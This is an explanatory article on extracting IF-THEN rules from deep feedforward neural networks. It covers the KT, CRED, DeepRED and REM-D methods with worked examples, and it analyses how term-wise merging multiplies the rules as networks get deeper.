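# Layer-by-layer rule extraction from deep feedforward networks

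## Neural networks, decision trees and rule extraction

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a set of IF-THEN rules that classify inputs as the network does. Layer-by-layer rule extraction first learns rules that connect each layer of the network to the layer before it, then combines them into rules that lead from the inputs to the predicted class. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers, dates the earliest method to 1988, and finds that most of the methods suit only networks with few layers.

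Researchers want rules because a network's weights are very hard to read. A typical network has hundreds or thousands of them, and the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others. In *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke mentions medicine, power systems and financial markets as fields where a hidden malfunction could do serious harm and where someone may have to validate a model before using it. The main argument for looking inside the network is Zilke's hope that rules about single neurons will expose "hidden features", useful combinations of the raw inputs that the network formed during training.

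### Networks and activations

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers through which numbers flow in one direction. The notation here follows *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, which extended the layer-by-layer approach to deep networks. Layer h0 holds the inputs x1, x2, …, xn, layers h1 to hk are the hidden layers, and layer h(k+1) is the output layer, with one neuron for each class. A network is deep if k is at least 2. Researchers often describe a network by its layer sizes, so a 5-10-5-2 network has five inputs, hidden layers of ten and five neurons, and two outputs.

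Each neuron takes the numbers a1, …, an from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b (the bias) and applies a fixed function f:

activation = f(w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + b)

The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The logistic function, a common choice of f, maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and the rectified linear unit replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged. The network predicts the class whose output neuron has the highest activation.

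The third neuron of layer h2 is h2,3. In a network with a single hidden layer, the first index is unnecessary, so h1, h2 and so on stand for the individual hidden neurons.

After training fixes the weights, we can run a set of examples through the network and record every activation in a table with one row per example and one column per neuron. The tree-based methods work from this table.

### From trees to rules

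A decision tree classifies an example by a series of tests. Each inner node tests one value, each branch is an outcome of the test, and each leaf names a class. Zilke gives a small tree as an illustration. Its root tests whether x1 exceeds 20. If so, the class is y1. If not, the tree tests x2, which can be 1, 2 or 3, and gives y2 for the first two values and y1 for the third. Following each path from the root to a leaf yields four rules:

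- IF x1 > 20 THEN y1
- IF x1 ≤ 20 AND x2 = 1 THEN y2
- IF x1 ≤ 20 AND x2 = 2 THEN y2
- IF x1 ≤ 20 AND x2 = 3 THEN y1

Each test in a rule is called a term, and the conjunction of terms in the IF part is called the premise. Because the paths of a tree never overlap, exactly one of its rules applies to any example.

A tree learner builds the tree from the top down. At each node it tries the available tests, keeps the one that best separates the classes, and repeats the procedure on the examples in each branch. It stops when a node contains only one class, or earlier if the user prefers a smaller tree. C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993, scores tests by their gain ratio. Its successor, C5.0, is faster and uses less memory, according to Quinlan (2011). CART, a 1984 method by Leo Breiman and colleagues, splits every node in two and usually scores splits by the Gini index, a different measure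 of how mixed the classes are.

The gain ratio is computed from entropy, −Σ p·log2(p), where p is the share of each class at a node. Suppose a node holds ten examples, five of each class, so its entropy is 1 bit. The test h2 ≤ 0.5 puts four examples of class 2 in one branch, and five of class 1 and one of class 2 in the other. The pure branch has entropy 0 and the mixed one 0.65. Their average, weighted by branch size, is 0.39 bits, so the gain is 0.61. C4.5 then divides the gain by the entropy of the 4-to-6 split, 0.97, to get a gain ratio of 0.63. Dividing by the split's entropy penalises tests that scatter the examples over many small branches.

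A learner can also use this procedure to split on hidden activations instead of inputs, or to predict whether an activation is above some threshold. Rules whose premises test hidden activations, or whose conclusions describe them (IF x1 > 20 THEN h2 > 0.5), form an intermediate rule set.

Each test in a decision tree compares one value with a constant, so the tree divides the input space into boxes. It can only approximate a slanted boundary, such as that of x1 > x2, with a staircase of small boxes. This is a weakness when extracting rules from a network, because a neuron computes a weighted sum and so its boundaries are usually slanted.

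### Measuring a rule set

A rule set is a collection of rules that together act as a classifier. Rules that do not come from a single tree can overlap. When they conflict, either the highest-ranked applicable rule determines the class or all applicable rules vote. A default rule (e.g. ELSE y1) gives the class for examples that no other rule covers.

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the rules and the network give the same class, whether or not that class is right, and it is the relevant measure for explaining a network. The two can differ considerably. If a network is right on 90 of 100 test examples in a two-class problem and the rules agree with it on 95, the accuracy of the rules can be anything from 85 to 95 percent, depending on whether the five disagreements fall on the network's correct answers or on its mistakes.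 Conversely, rules with the same 90 percent accuracy as the network could have a fidelity of only 80 percent, if the two never err on the same example.

Comprehensibility is harder to measure, so most authors use size instead, measured as the number of rules, the total number of terms, or the average rule length (terms divided by rules). The four rules above have seven terms and an average length of 1.75. Zilke concedes that critics have listed drawbacks of this substitute, but uses it because it is simple and allows comparison with earlier work.

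### The 1995 taxonomy and the pedagogical baseline

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed the classification that the field still uses. It sorts methods by the form of their rules, the quality of those rules, how much computation the algorithm needs, how well the method carries over to other kinds of network, and translucency, meaning how much the method uses the network's internal structure.

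Translucency has three values. A decompositional method uses the network's internal activations or weights. It describes hidden and output neurons by rules, then combines these into rules for the whole network. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns only from its inputs and outputs. An eclectic method mixes the two. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Zilke counts an algorithm by Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik as eclectic, although it mostly analyses single neurons, because one step checks how much an input affects the whole network's output.

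Every pedagogical method that can handle one hidden layer can in principle handle ten, since it never touches them. A decompositional method therefore has to justify its extra work, and the usual yardstick is the pedagogical baseline. In the form that Zilke and colleagues used, it goes as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Discard the true classes.
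3. Run C4.5 on the inputs, with the network's predictions as the classes to learn.
4. Turn each path of the resulting tree into a rule.

Zilke and colleagues gave the baseline the same C4.5 settings as their own method, so the main difference between the two is the use of the hidden layers. The baseline is a fairly weak comparison because it generates no extra examples, whereas stronger pedagogical methods use the network to classify as many artificial inputs as they need. For example, Trepan, which Craven (1996) introduced in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, generates extra examples whenever too few training examples reach a node of its tree.

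The five networks in the DeepRED experiments were between 96.9 and 100 percent accurate on their training data, so their predictions differed from the true classes on at most about 3 percent of the training examples. A decision tree fitted to those predictions is therefore nearly the same as the tree that ordinary tree learning would produce from the true classes.

### Fu's KT method

Before researchers fitted decision trees to activations, decompositional methods extracted rules by searching through the weights. LiMin Fu's KT (Knowledgetron) algorithm is an early example. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, applied it to detecting wind shear with infrared sensors, and Fu (1994), in *Rule generation from neural networks*, formally proved that it is sound.

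The method treats each hidden and output neuron as either on (activation near 1) or off (activation near 0). For each neuron, it searches for combinations of inputs that guarantee the neuron is on, whatever the other inputs are. Towell and Shavlik (1993) describe their own two-step version of this search in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The algorithm first finds sets of positively weighted inputs whose weights add up to more than the neuron's threshold. For each set, it then finds the negatively weighted inputs that could bring the sum back below the threshold and adds the condition that they be off.

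A neuron from Craven's thesis is small enough to do by hand. It has five on/off inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. No single input reaches 9. The larger sets give:

| Inputs that are on | Sum | Sum if x5 is also on | Resulting rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x2, x3 | 8 | 4 | none |
| x1, x2 | 10 | 6 | IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN on |
| x1, x3 | 10 | 6 | IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 THEN on |
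| x1, x2, x3 | 14 | 10 | IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 THEN on |

The input x4 has weight 0, so it has no effect on the neuron. KT also searches for disconfirming rules, which guarantee that the neuron is off. One such rule is IF NOT x1 THEN off, because the other inputs can contribute at most 8, which is too little to turn the neuron on.

The number of candidate premises grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron with n on/off inputs has 3^n possible premises, because each input can appear, appear negated or be absent. The sign of a weight shows which of the two forms can help to switch the neuron on, which reduces the count to 2^n. For 30 inputs that is still more than a billion premises for one neuron, and each further input doubles the number. Craven reports that Fu limited the length of the premises to reduce the search. A limit of three terms leaves 4,526 candidates for 30 inputs,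 but the search then misses any rule that needs a longer premise. In Craven's neuron, a limit of two terms would miss all three rules in the table. Towell and Shavlik estimated that for one of their molecular-biology problems, even the smallest safe limit could require considering more than 100,000 sets. They capped the number of rules instead and obtained about 300 per problem, but they note that following the network more closely would take many more rules.

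Once every neuron has its rules, KT rewrites them using only the original inputs. Suppose the output is on if any of three hidden neurons, h1, h2 or h3, is on, and that h1 is on IF x1 AND x2, h2 IF x2 AND x3 AND x4, and h3 IF x5. Replacing each hidden neuron with the premise of its rule gives three rules for the output.

This logic allows more than one hidden layer, and KT does go through a network layer by layer. But Zilke and colleagues found that most earlier decompositional methods could handle only one. Lack of demand probably explains part of this. In theory, a single hidden layer is enough to approximate any reasonably smooth function, and the standard training algorithm worked worse as layers were added.

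The on/off assumption is a more basic obstacle. It is harmless for inputs that are always 0 or 1, but Craven points out that hidden neurons in trained networks often use the values in between. For example, if the neuron from the table were in a second hidden layer, its inputs would themselves be activations, and x1 and x2 could both be 0.8 while the others are 0. Both count as on, so the rule IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 predicts that the neuron is on. The actual sum is 0.8·6 + 0.8·4 = 8, which is below the threshold, so the neuron is off. Each additional hidden layer can introduce more errors of this kind. With rectified linear units, "on" has no fixed value because activations have no upper limit.

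Craven also observed that methods that extract rules for every hidden neuron produce larger rule sets for larger networks, even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

In 2000, Hiroshi Tsukimoto published a method that avoids the exponential search. Its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, though it too describes each neuron by the input combinations that push it past its threshold. A year later, Makoto Sato and Tsukimoto introduced CRED, which fits decision trees to recorded activations instead of searching through the weights, so it can place thresholds at different activation values, such as 0.5 or 0.6.

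## Fitting trees between layers in CRED and DeepRED

CRED (Continuous/discrete Rule Extractor via Decision tree induction) works on networks with one hidden layer. It first uses C4.5 to build a decision tree that predicts the network's class from the activations of the hidden neurons. For each threshold in that tree, it then uses C4.5 to build another tree that predicts from the inputs whether the activation is above the threshold. Finally, CRED merges the rules from all the trees so that only tests on inputs remain.

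CRED fits its trees only to the activations that the training examples produce, so it needs the training data as well as the network, as *NN2Rules* (2022), a paper on a different extraction method, points out. In slides on the deep version of CRED, Zilke and colleagues describe the approach as decompositional with respect to neurons but pedagogical with respect to each neuron's behaviour. In other words, CRED analyses the network neuron by neuron but treats each neuron as a black box. The trees can therefore be wrong about inputs unlike any training example, even though the weights determine the neuron's output exactly.

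### CRED on a small example

Zilke adapts a short example from Sato and Tsukimoto's paper. It has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and two inputs, x1 and x2 (i0 and i1 in Zilke's notation). The input x1 is numeric, and x2 is categorical, with the values a, b and c.

The first tree tests h2. If h2 ≤ 0.5, the class is 2. If not, the tree tests h1, and gives class 1 for h1 ≤ 0.6 and class 2 for h1 > 0.6. Only one path leads to class 1:

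- IF h2 > 0.5 AND h1 ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

This rule has two terms, and CRED fits a new tree for each. For h2 > 0.5, it goes back to the table of activations and labels each training example true if its h2 is above 0.5 and false otherwise. C4.5 then learns to predict these labels from x1 and x2. The resulting tree has four leaves, three of which predict true:

- IF x1 > 0.5 THEN h2 > 0.5
- IF x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 = a THEN h2 > 0.5
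- IF x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 = b THEN h2 > 0.5

The remaining leaf, x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 = c, predicts that h2 is at most 0.5. For the term h1 ≤ 0.6, Zilke assumes that the tree gives a single rule:

- IF x1 ≤ 0.4 THEN h1 ≤ 0.6

The class 1 rule requires both terms to hold. To rewrite it, CRED picks one premise for h2 > 0.5 and one for h1 ≤ 0.6, joins them with AND, and does this for every possible pair. Three premises and one premise make three pairs:

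| Premise for h2 > 0.5 | Premise for h1 ≤ 0.6 | Merged premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 > 0.5 | x1 ≤ 0.4 | none, because x1 cannot be both |
| x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 = a | x1 ≤ 0.4 | x1 ≤ 0.4 AND x2 = a |
| x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 = b | x1 ≤ 0.4 | x1 ≤ 0.4 AND x2 = b |

The first pair contradicts itself, so CRED deletes it. In the other two, the term x1 ≤ 0.5 is redundant, because any x1 that is at most 0.4 is also at most 0.5. Two rules are left:

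- IF x1 ≤ 0.4 AND x2 = a THEN class 1
- IF x1 ≤ 0.4 AND x2 = b THEN class 1

The leaves that predict false in the same trees give the rules for class 2. The path h2 ≤ 0.5 becomes x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 = c. The path h2 > 0.5 AND h1 > 0.6 again produces three pairs, this time all satisfiable: x1 > 0.5 alone, x1 between 0.4 and 0.5 with x2 = a, and x1 between 0.4 and 0.5 with x2 = b. Together, the six rules cover every input exactly once.

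Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of merging term-wise because it replaces each term of a premise separately and then forms every combination of the replacements. DeepRED and REM-D also use term-wise substitution.

### DeepRED

When Zilke began work on extracting rules from deep networks, Zilke found only one existing extraction program, Trepan's, and adapting it looked like as much work as writing a new one. CRED seemed a promising method to extend. Zilke did not expect it to be fast but thought it might be more precise than black-box methods. It might also recover functions that are very hard for tree learners, if the network's hidden layers had already broken them into simpler parts.

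The extension adds one more round of trees for each additional hidden layer. For a network with hidden layers h1 to hk, DeepRED does the following:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record all activations and predicted classes.
2. Pick a class, and label each example true if the network predicts that class and false if it does not. Fit a C4.5 tree that predicts these labels from the activations of the last hidden layer, hk. Turn the paths that end in true into rules.
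3. List the terms in the premises of these rules and remove duplicates. Each term is a test on one neuron of hk, such as hk,3 > 0.7.
4. For each term, label every training example true or false by applying the term to the recorded activation. Fit a C4.5 tree that predicts these labels from the activations of the layer before, h(k−1), and turn the paths that end in true into rules for the term.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer further back each time. In general, the activations of layer h(j−1) predict the terms about layer hj. The last trees use the inputs, h0, to predict the terms about h1.
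6. Merge the intermediate rule sets, starting at the output. Replace the terms about hk in the class rules with the rules over h(k−1), delete contradictory rules and redundant terms, then replace the terms about h(k−1), and so on until the rules test only inputs.
7. Go back to step 2 for the next class.

These steps follow the text of the DeepRED paper rather than its pseudocode, where the indices are off by one in places. As written, the pseudocode's main loop ends with rules over h1 and never reaches the inputs.

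Removing duplicates matters because several rules often share a term. In Zilke's version of the algorithm, if a term already has a tree, DeepRED copies the result instead of running C4.5 again. But h2,1 > 0.5 and h2,1 > 0.6 are different terms, so each needs its own tree, and the two trees can contradict each other. For some inputs, one tree might predict that h2,1 > 0.6 while the other predicts that h2,1 ≤ 0.5.

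The labels in step 4 always come from the network's actual activations, not from another tree's predictions, so a mistake in one tree does not affect the labels C4.5 uses to fit the next. However, later trees cannot correct the mistake, and the merged rules contain the errors of all the trees they came from.

Zilke and colleagues restricted C4.5 to two-way splits and a maximum depth of ten. They also had it stop splitting a node if the share of the node's most common label exceeded a threshold (92, 95 or 99 percent in their experiments), or if the node held less than a given percentage of the training examples (2, 1 or 0 percent).

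The first of these settings can greatly affect rare terms. Suppose that h2,1 > 0.9 is true for only 3 percent of the training examples. At the root of its tree, 97 percent of the labels are false, so with a threshold of 95 percent C4.5 stops immediately and predicts false for every example. The term then has no rules to replace it, so the merge drops any rule that contains it. With a threshold of 99 percent, C4.5 would look for the inputs that make the term true.

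### A network with two hidden layers

A made-up network shows the whole procedure. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers of two rectified linear units each:

- h1,1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h1,2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h2,1 = max(0, h1,1 + h1,2)
- h2,2 = max(0, h1,1 − h1,2)

The output neuron for class 1 computes h2,1 + 0.1·h2,2, and the one for class 2 always outputs 0.6. In effect, the network predicts class 1 when the two inputs are far apart. With 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as the possible values of each input, there are nine training examples:

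| x1 | x2 | h1,1 | h1,2 | h2,1 | h2,2 | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
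| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For class 1, the tree over the last hidden layer needs only one test. If we put each threshold halfway between neighbouring values, the rule is:

- IF h2,1 > 0.6 THEN class 1

The next tree predicts whether h2,1 > 0.6 from h1,1 and h1,2. The label is true for two examples, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The best first test is on either of the two neurons, since they tie. Taking h1,1 first gives two rules:

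- IF h1,1 > 0.6 THEN h2,1 > 0.6
- IF h1,1 ≤ 0.6 AND h1,2 > 0.6 THEN h2,1 > 0.6

These contain three different terms, which DeepRED has to express through the inputs. Only the example (0.9, 0.1) satisfies h1,1 > 0.6, and only (0.1, 0.9) satisfies h1,2 > 0.6. Breaking ties in favour of x1 again, the trees give:

- IF x1 > 0.7 AND x2 ≤ 0.3 THEN h1,1 > 0.6
- IF x1 ≤ 0.7 THEN h1,1 ≤ 0.6
- IF x1 > 0.7 AND x2 > 0.3 THEN h1,1 ≤ 0.6
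- IF x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 > 0.7 THEN h1,2 > 0.6

Now the merging starts. Replacing h2,1 > 0.6 in the class rule gives two rules for class 1, with the premises h1,1 > 0.6 and h1,1 ≤ 0.6 AND h1,2 > 0.6. The first of these premises becomes x1 > 0.7 AND x2 ≤ 0.3. The other has two terms, with two rules for h1,1 ≤ 0.6 and one for h1,2 > 0.6, so there are two combinations:

- x1 ≤ 0.7 AND x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 > 0.7, which shortens to x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 > 0.7
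- x1 > 0.7 AND x2 > 0.3 AND x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 > 0.7, which no input can satisfy

The final result is:

- IF x1 > 0.7 AND x2 ≤ 0.3 THEN class 1
- IF x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 > 0.7 THEN class 1

The rules agree with the network on all nine training examples but not on every other input. For x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25, the rules give class 1, while the network's output for class 1 is only 0.55 and it predicts class 2. For x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0, the rules give class 2 and the network predicts class 1. They disagree because h1,1 has a slanted boundary that depends on the difference between the inputs, and the tree over the inputs replaces this boundary with a box.

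In this example, a C4.5 tree fitted directly to the nine predicted classes gives, after clean-up, the same two rules as extraction through the hidden layers. However, this pedagogical baseline cannot provide the intermediate rules, which show that the network treats "x1 much larger than x2" and "x2 much larger than x1" as separate cases before combining them in h2,1.

### Deleting contradictory rules and redundant terms

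Merging combines premises from trees that C4.5 learned separately, so the merged premises often contain contradictory or redundant terms. Zilke and colleagues give i1 < 0.1 AND i1 > 0.2 as an example of a premise that no input can satisfy, and i1 > 0.4 AND i1 > 0.5 as an example of one with a redundant term.

Redundant conditions and contradictory premises are easy to detect. For each numeric variable in a premise, we keep only the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, so i1 > 0.4 AND i1 > 0.5 AND i1 ≤ 0.9 becomes i1 > 0.5 AND i1 ≤ 0.9. If the lower bound is equal to or above the upper bound, no value satisfies both, and we can delete the rule. A premise is also contradictory if it requires a categorical variable to have two different values.

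Neither kind of deletion changes which values satisfy the premises, but the deletions do limit the length of the rules. After the clean-up, a premise has at most two terms for each numeric input, so a rule over five numeric inputs has at most ten terms, however many hidden layers the network has. The number of rules has no comparable limit and can grow very quickly with depth.

DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant terms after every merge. A contradictory rule left in the set would go through all the remaining substitutions and could turn into many useless rules. Zilke and colleagues report that these deletions reduce computing time and memory use "drastically", though they give no figures for this step alone.

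The check covers one neuron at a time, so it misses some impossible premises. In the network above, h1,1 and h1,2 can never both be positive, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 have opposite signs. A rule with the premise h1,1 > 0.6 AND h1,2 > 0.6 would still pass the check, because the bounds on each neuron don't conflict. The contradiction appears only when DeepRED replaces these terms with tests on the inputs, which would require x1 to be both above 0.7 and at most 0.3. In a deeper network, such rules can remain through several merges before a clean-up removes them.

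DeepRED does not simplify the rules in any other way. For instance, it would not combine the two final rules of the CRED example into IF x1 ≤ 0.4 AND (x2 = a OR x2 = b) THEN class 1. Zilke reports that Sato and Tsukimoto did include a rule simplification step in CRED.

### Neurons that drop out

DeepRED fits trees only for terms that appear in a rule, so it fits none for a neuron that no tree tests. In the network with two hidden layers, the tree for class 1 does not test h2,2, so DeepRED fits no tree to predict h2,2 from the layer before. This can save a lot of work in larger networks, because skipping a neuron also means skipping any earlier neurons that only its trees would have tested.

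Zilke noticed this when considering whether to add a pruning step from FERNN, a method that Rudy Setiono and Wee Kheng Leow published in 2000. FERNN runs C4.5 on the hidden activations and keeps only the neurons that appear in the tree. Zilke worked out how to extend this to several hidden layers, by going back one layer at a time and fitting trees to the split points of the layer after, and found that DeepRED was already doing exactly that. (Pruning the inputs is a separate step, which DeepRED can borrow from another method, RxREN.)

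A neuron that the tree leaves out can still influence the network's output. For example, h2,2 contributes to the output for class 1 with a weight of 0.1. If x1 exceeds x2 by 0.58, then h2,1 and h2,2 are both 0.58 and the output is 0.638, which is enough for class 1. The rule IF h2,1 > 0.6 THEN class 1 misses this case. None of the nine training examples falls in the range where h2,2 makes a difference, so the tree does not test it.

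A neuron can also be missing from the rules because it duplicates another. If two neurons have nearly the same activations, a tree can use either, and a small change in the training data could change which one it uses. The neurons in the rules are therefore enough to predict the class on the training examples, apart from the trees' errors, but they are not necessarily the most important ones in the network.

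### REM-D

REM-D, from 2021, keeps the basic procedure of DeepRED but uses a newer tree learner and merges the rules earlier. Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, in *REM*, developed it to extract rules from networks trained on breast cancer data. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Start with one rule: IF the output for this class is above 1/u THEN this class, where u is the number of classes.
2. List the distinct terms in the current rules.
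3. For each term, use C5.0 to learn rules that predict it from the activations of the layer before.
4. Substitute these rules into the current ones immediately, forming every combination.
5. Delete contradictory rules and redundant terms.
6. Return to step 2 with the rules that are left, until they test only inputs.

The final rule set combines the rules for all classes. To classify an example, REM-D counts how many rules of each class apply to it and picks the class with the most.

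REM-D's starting threshold of 1/u equals DeepRED's threshold of 0.5 only when there are two classes. Suppose a network with three classes outputs 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. It predicts the first class, but no output is above 0.5. Zilke's thesis avoids this problem by recording the output of the predicted class as 1 and all others as 0. REM-D instead lowers the threshold to 1/3. Because the outputs add up to 1, at least one of them always exceeds 1/u unless they are all equal. But here two of them do, so C5.0 would learn to treat the input as a member of both classes, and the final vote has to decide between them.

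Shams and colleagues chose C5.0 because it is fast, uses little memory, and produces smaller and more accurate rule sets than C4.5. After growing a tree, C5.0 removes branches that hardly affect the error, turns the remaining paths into rules, and then prunes these rules according to how much they contribute to accuracy. Fewer and shorter intermediate rules mean fewer terms to explain in the next layer and fewer combinations to form.

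Merging early saves memory. DeepRED has to store the intermediate rules for all layers until it starts merging, while REM-D only has to store the current rules and those for one more layer.

It also saves time, because REM-D never learns rules for terms that the clean-up has already removed. Suppose that, in a network with three hidden layers, merging produces a rule with this premise:

- h2,2 > 0.7 AND h2,2 ≤ 0.4 AND h2,5 > 0.1

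REM-D deletes the rule immediately. If no other rule contains h2,5 > 0.1, it never runs C5.0 for that term. DeepRED detects the contradiction only during merging, after fitting a tree over h1 for each of the three terms and further trees over the inputs for every term in those trees.

The order of learning and merging should make little difference to the final rules. The rules for a term depend only on the recorded activations, so the same learner with the same settings produces the same rules before or after a merge. If REM-D's rules are more faithful to the network than DeepRED's, the likely reason is therefore its use of C5.0 rather than its early merging.

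Shams and colleagues did not test this because they considered DeepRED too demanding in time and memory for a direct comparison. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, two of whom also worked on REM-D, write that REM-D does better than DeepRED in practice on scalability, rule set size and fidelity. They had no up-to-date implementation of DeepRED for their own experiments, so they used a version with C5.0 in place of C4.5. Both methods therefore used the same tree learner, which makes the comparison a fairer test of early merging.

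REM-D still forms every combination of the rules for a premise's terms. Shams and colleagues calculate that its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of layers and with the number of terms in a rule.

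## How merging multiplies the rules as depth increases

Term-wise substitution forms every combination of replacements, so a premise with two terms, one with N1 replacement rules and the other with N2, becomes N1·N2 rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues illustrate this step with a diagram. In the CRED example, one term had three replacement rules and the other had one, giving three rules. With ten replacement rules for each term, a two-term premise would become 100 rules and a five-term premise 100,000.

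Merging multiplies the rules because a premise may contain only ANDs. A term holds if any one of its replacement premises holds, so substitution turns the original premise into an AND of ORs, such as (A OR B) AND (C OR D OR E). The algorithm then has to multiply out the brackets, as in algebra, which gives six rules with the premises A AND C, A AND D and so on.

Merging also makes the premises longer, because each merged premise contains all the terms of the premises it combines. At the next layer down, each term needs its own replacement, so there are more choices to combine.

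### The worst case

We can derive how fast the rules would multiply without clean-up, though this result is not published. Suppose every term in every layer has r replacement rules with q terms each, and that we start from a single class rule with q terms.

1. The first substitution has r choices for each of q terms, so it gives r^q rules. Each joins q premises of q terms and so has q² terms.
2. The next substitution turns each of these rules into r^(q²) rules. The total is r^q · r^(q²) = r^(q+q²), with q³ terms per rule.
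3. After s substitutions, there are r^(q+q²+…+q^s) rules.

A network with k hidden layers needs k substitutions. For r = q = 2, the numbers are:

| Hidden layers | Terms per rule | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,073,741,824 |

The trees that produce these numbers could each have just four leaves, two of which predict true. For three hidden layers, the trees contain at most 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 replacement rules in total, and merging expands these into 16,384.

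The total grows faster with the length of the replacement rules than with their number. With three hidden layers, raising r from 2 to 3 increases the total to about 4.8 million, while raising q from 2 to 3 increases it to about 550 billion.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues state that the running time of both DeepRED and REM-D is exponential in the depth of the network and the size of the training set. The growth in the table is even faster, because the exponent grows exponentially with depth. Clean-up after every merge slows this growth by leaving at most two terms per neuron. A premise over a layer of n neurons then has at most 2n terms, so a substitution can multiply the number of rules by at most r^(2n). That makes the worst case exponential in depth, consistent with the published statement. The bound is still very loose, since for 16 neurons and r = 2 it allows the number of rules to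 increase by a factor of about four billion per layer.

The size of the training set limits the size of the trees. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that a tree fitted to N examples has at most N leaves and no path with more than N − 1 tests. More examples therefore allow both r and q to increase, and q is in the exponent. DeepRED limits tree depth to ten, so q is at most ten.

*NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which proposes a different extraction method, gives the number of input attributes as the cause instead, and concludes that DeepRED and its successors typically scale only to very small networks. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula above, but it affects how many merged rules remain after the clean-up.

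### Why real rule sets are smaller

Two replacement premises can contradict each other only if they test the same variable. In the CRED example, both trees tested x1, and one of the three combinations was impossible. If the tree for h1 ≤ 0.6 had tested a third input instead of x1, all three combinations would have been possible. Contradictions should therefore be common in networks with few inputs and narrow layers, and rare in networks with hundreds of pixels as inputs.

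Deleting a redundant term reduces the number of combinations in the next merge. Suppose a premise is h2,1 > 0.4 AND h2,1 > 0.5 AND h2,4 ≤ 0.3, and each term has ten replacement rules. Substituting for all three terms would give 1,000 combinations, but deleting the redundant h2,1 > 0.4 first reduces this to 100.

Trees for different terms also often share thresholds, since they all split on neurons from the same preceding layer. If two trees split h1,3 at 0.5, a premise that combines a rule from each contains either the same term twice, so one copy is redundant, or two contradictory terms.

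The clean-up looks at one rule at a time, so it cannot detect that a whole rule is unnecessary. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz point out in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (2017) that DeepRED can be left with very similar rules that provide no more information than one simpler rule would.

For some functions, none of this helps. Zilke built a network by hand that predicts class 1 if an odd number of its eight on/off inputs are 1 (the XOR problem). It combines the inputs in pairs, then the pairs into halves, then the two halves. The number of 1s is odd if it is odd in the left half and even in the right, or the other way round, which makes two rules with two terms each. Each term, such as "odd in the left half", is in turn replaced by two rules with two terms each. If each stage counts as one substitution, the number of rules grows from 2 to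 8 to 128. This is the worst case for two starting rules, because the parts of the network share no inputs, so their rules never conflict.

No other way of merging could produce fewer than 128 rules, because changing any single input changes the class. Every rule therefore has to test all eight inputs and covers only one of the 128 odd combinations. If the stages were described separately, 26 rules with two terms each would be enough. The merged set is larger because its rules describe the network in terms of its inputs alone.

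### Rules that no training example satisfies

When the replacement rules come straight from the leaves of trees, an example can satisfy at most one of the merged rules that replace a single upper rule. Any two of these merged rules use different replacements for at least one term. Those replacements are different leaves of the same tree, and no example can reach both.

A large product must therefore contain many rules that apply to no training example. If a premise has six terms with five replacement rules each, there are 15,625 combinations. One of the networks in the DeepRED experiments had 1,239 training examples, so at least 14,386 of the combinations would apply to none of them. The clean-up removes such a rule only if it contradicts itself, so every rule that some input could satisfy stays in the set.

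Rules that match no training example can still be correct. DeepRED's most accurate rule set for the XOR network had 1,024 terms, the same number as the 128 correct rules contain. Only 73 of the 150 training examples had an odd number of 1s, so the other 55 rules matched no training example, yet they classified the unseen inputs correctly. This happened because the network treats its parts separately, so trees that are correct for each part are also correct for new combinations of parts. In a network without this structure, a rule that matches no training example is an untested guess.

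The argument about exclusion holds only for unpruned trees. González and colleagues note that the rules for two opposite terms, such as h2,2 > 0.5 and h2,2 ≤ 0.5, are complementary when they come from a tree, but after pruning, both or neither may apply to an example. The same can happen in REM-D, because C5.0 prunes the rules it produces.

### DeepRED's failed runs

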